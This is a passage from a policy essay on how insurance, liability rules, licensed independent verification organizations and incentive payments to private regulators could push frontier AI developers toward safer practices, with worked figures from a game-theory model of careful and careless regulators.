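These proposals depend on developers being liable for damage. The Trump administration favours liability over new safety rules, but Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents establish who must pay for damage by AI agents or how careful developers have to be. If a court held the user responsible, the developer's insurer would owe nothing, even if the audit had been poor. A law requiring insurance would therefore also need to define what developers are liable for.

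Insurers would also compete for the same six or so large customers. Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. CSIS cites a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, which found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover while their security requirements stayed shallow and inconsistently enforced. An AI insurer that demanded a strict audit could lose OpenAI to one that required only a questionnaire. The lenient insurer would bear the losses, but perhaps only years later, after the managers who wrote the policy had moved to other jobs.

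### The cover on sale in 2026

Many insurers are trying to avoid AI risks altogether. More than 60 filed requests in 2026 to exclude AI from their business policies, according to CSIS, and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. One proposed exclusion covers claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose cover because an opponent's lawyer alleged that AI was used.

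Older policies may still cover AI without mentioning it, which the industry calls silent coverage. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) warn that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent and unpriced. An insurer that doesn't know it covers a risk has no reason to pay for an audit of it.

A few firms sell explicit AI cover:

- Munich Re pays if an AI system performs worse than an agreed standard. It insures a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself.
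- Armilla covers false or inaccurate output and breaches of regulations, for up to $25 million.
- The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) covers AI agents for up to $50 million. It requires certification against its own standard, with outside tests every quarter.
- Beazley asks customers structured questions about how they govern AI.

AIUC comes closest to Ronen's idea, because customers can't get its insurance without outside tests. But its customers are mostly businesses that build or use AI agents, such as the voice company ElevenLabs, and the tests examine those agents, not how a frontier developer trained the underlying model or whether it monitors the model's behaviour inside the company. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, told Fortune in January that insurers that sell big companies business-interruption cover might also start requiring audits of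 the models those companies use.

Frontier developers can buy little insurance. CSIS cites a report that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks. That is far less than the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay from its own funds to settle a copyright case.

Such a low limit weakens the insurer's interest in safety. Suppose a careful audit shows that a model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster in the next year, when the insurer had assumed 1%. With a $300 million policy, the insurer's expected loss rises from $3 million to $15 million, so it would pay up to $12 million for that information. If the disaster would cause $10 billion in damage, the total expected damage rises by $400 million. The insurer bears only 3% of that increase, so it might not think a very thorough audit is worth the cost.

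Insurers also have little data for setting premiums. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that the technology changes too fast for past claims to be a good guide, and proposes that insurers use scores from safety tests instead. Several of its many authors work for AIUC, which sells this kind of insurance, but the proposal is sensible and would give evaluators a new kind of customer. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests that the federal government make insurers estimate losses from hypothetical AI disasters, as it already does for terrorist attacks. The estimates would help insurers decide how much money to hold in reserve, but would still be partly guesswork.

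### Losses beyond any policy

Insurers normally rely on their customers having accidents at different times. In AI, one fault could affect many customers at once, because three companies supply the models in over 80% of business uses, according to Trout and colleagues. They estimate that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion if it set off a slowdown. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) places some AI risks outside private insurance.

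The United States addressed this problem in nuclear power with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Power plants carry private insurance, the whole industry contributes to a second layer after a serious accident, and the government backs both. CSIS describes a possible AI version from *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. It recommends using public money only after the industry's runs out, so that developers still bear some of the losses. But AI is harder to fit into such a scheme than nuclear power, because a faulty model could damage thousands of businesses at once, and disputes over which losses count could last years.

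Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure the largest developers directly, with compulsory premiums based on each developer's risk. The government could then reward safer developers without going through insurers. It would still need someone to measure the risk, and a developer could lobby officials for a lower premium, which a government that wanted its AI companies to grow might grant.

Investors could also take some of the risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers receive regular payments from a developer but lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. Buyers would have good reason to want an independent audit first. But the bonds would have the same weakness as insurance, because buyers can't lose more than they invested.

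Developers could also insure one another through a jointly owned insurer that enforces standards and reviews incidents, as Dattani (2026) and two colleagues from AIUC propose in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that when a developer can't pay the full cost of a catastrophe it causes, the other developers should be required to share the rest. This would encourage developers to monitor each other or set up such an insurer.

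If developers own the insurer, they could interfere with its auditors, as they could with a pooled fund. But as owners, they would also pay for the dangers those auditors miss. With six equal members, a $12 billion claim against one would cost each of the other five $2 billion. In any single audit, five members would therefore want the auditor to be strict, and only the member being audited would want it to be lenient. All six might still agree to be lenient about practices they share, such as training models faster than anyone can test them.

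None of these schemes works for a disaster that destroys the people who would pay. Trout acknowledges that governments can't pay for existential risks either. For those risks, the prospect of paying later gives auditors and insurers little extra reason to be careful, so penalties imposed before a disaster, such as losing a licence after a failed inspection, matter more.

### Licensed private regulators

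Other proposals would have the state license private auditors. Under what the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls "regulatory markets", a government would decide how safe AI must be, and developers would have to use a licensed auditor to check whether they meet that goal. The auditors would compete to find better ways of checking. Fathom turned a similar proposal into model legislation and calls the auditors independent verification organizations, or IVOs.

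Supporters argue that officials understand AI less well than developers do, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. They say private specialists can stay closer to the technology while the state still decides what counts as safe enough. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would require the largest developers to use licensed IVOs. An August article in Fortune argued that the bill would also create a market for this work and attract new people to it. That would help with the shortage of auditors, though training them would take several years.

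Connecticut's pilot begins in July 2027. Participation is voluntary, but a company whose AI system passes can use the result as evidence if someone sues it. An Ohio bill goes further. According to CSIS, it would have courts presume that a verified developer was not liable for harms in the category the independent verification organization (IVO) checked. A victim could overcome that presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of misconduct, such as lying to the IVO or concealing a serious risk.

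This protection gives developers a good reason to submit to an audit, but it could leave victims uncompensated when the audit misses a danger. If an honest IVO overlooks a fault and the developer hid nothing, the victim can probably recover nothing from the developer and bears the loss unless the law makes the IVO pay. Requiring IVOs to carry insurance for such cases would be fairer to victims and would give insurers a reason to check the IVOs' work.

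*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would usually choose and pay their IVO, so a strict one could still lose its clients. Fathom's answer is strong licensing with rules on conflicts of interest. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* criticises an OpenAI proposal because developers would hire their own auditors without such rules. CSIS makes a similar criticism of Illinois, which will require audits without licensing the auditors. Ohio's bill would forbid an IVO's staff from owning shares in, or working for, a company they verify. These rules would prevent some of the worst conflicts, but an IVO that followed them all could still fear losing one of its few clients.

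### Paying regulators to catch problems

A government could also pay private regulators for good work. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) recommends "vigilant incentives", under which the government pays a regulator unless it finds that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. The paper also used game theory to test a simpler method, a bounty for each unsafe company the regulator catches, and found that it fails.

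In the paper's model, a private regulator first decides whether to invest in good tests, and AI companies see this choice before deciding how safe to be. Good tests cost the regulator 1 and catch an unsafe company 60% of the time. A careless regulator spends nothing extra and catches no unsafe companies. The table shows the regulator's profit, calculated from the paper's formulas, when the government payment is 1.2, the amount in the paper's main example.

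| How companies behave | Bounty, careful regulator | Bounty, careless regulator | Vigilant pay, careful regulator | Vigilant pay, careless regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The middle row is the most important case. A careful regulator deters companies from behaving unsafely, so it catches nobody and earns no bounty. It then stops investing, and the companies become unsafe again. Vigilant pay rewards the regulator for the safety it has produced, even when there is nothing to catch. This doesn't help if companies ignore the regulator, as in the top row, because even good tests miss some unsafe companies and the regulator then loses its payment. When companies would be safe anyway, careless regulators receive vigilant pay without having improved safety.

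Bova and colleagues then simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that learned by copying whoever did best. Under vigilant pay, many but not all regulators became careful in the situations where society needed them to be. Higher payments deterred more recklessness but also slowed companies whose work posed little risk. Frontier AI has far fewer regulators and companies to learn from one another, so the simple calculation in the table may be a better guide than the simulation.

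The model also leaves out the main problem for AI auditors, which is that an auditor may find a fault and keep quiet to please a client. Regulators in the model may be lazy, but they never hide faults for this reason. Vigilant pay would still discourage hiding them, because a regulator that did so would risk the government's payment as well as its own reputation.

The size of the payment needed depends on how often the government discovers that a careless regulator has missed something. In the basic model it always does, so the payment only has to exceed the cost of good tests. If it finds out just one time in ten, a careless regulator keeps the money nine times in ten, and the payment must be more than ten times the cost of good tests. Secretly planting faults in some AI models would help the government catch careless regulators more often, and would probably be much cheaper than paying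 every regulator ten times as much.
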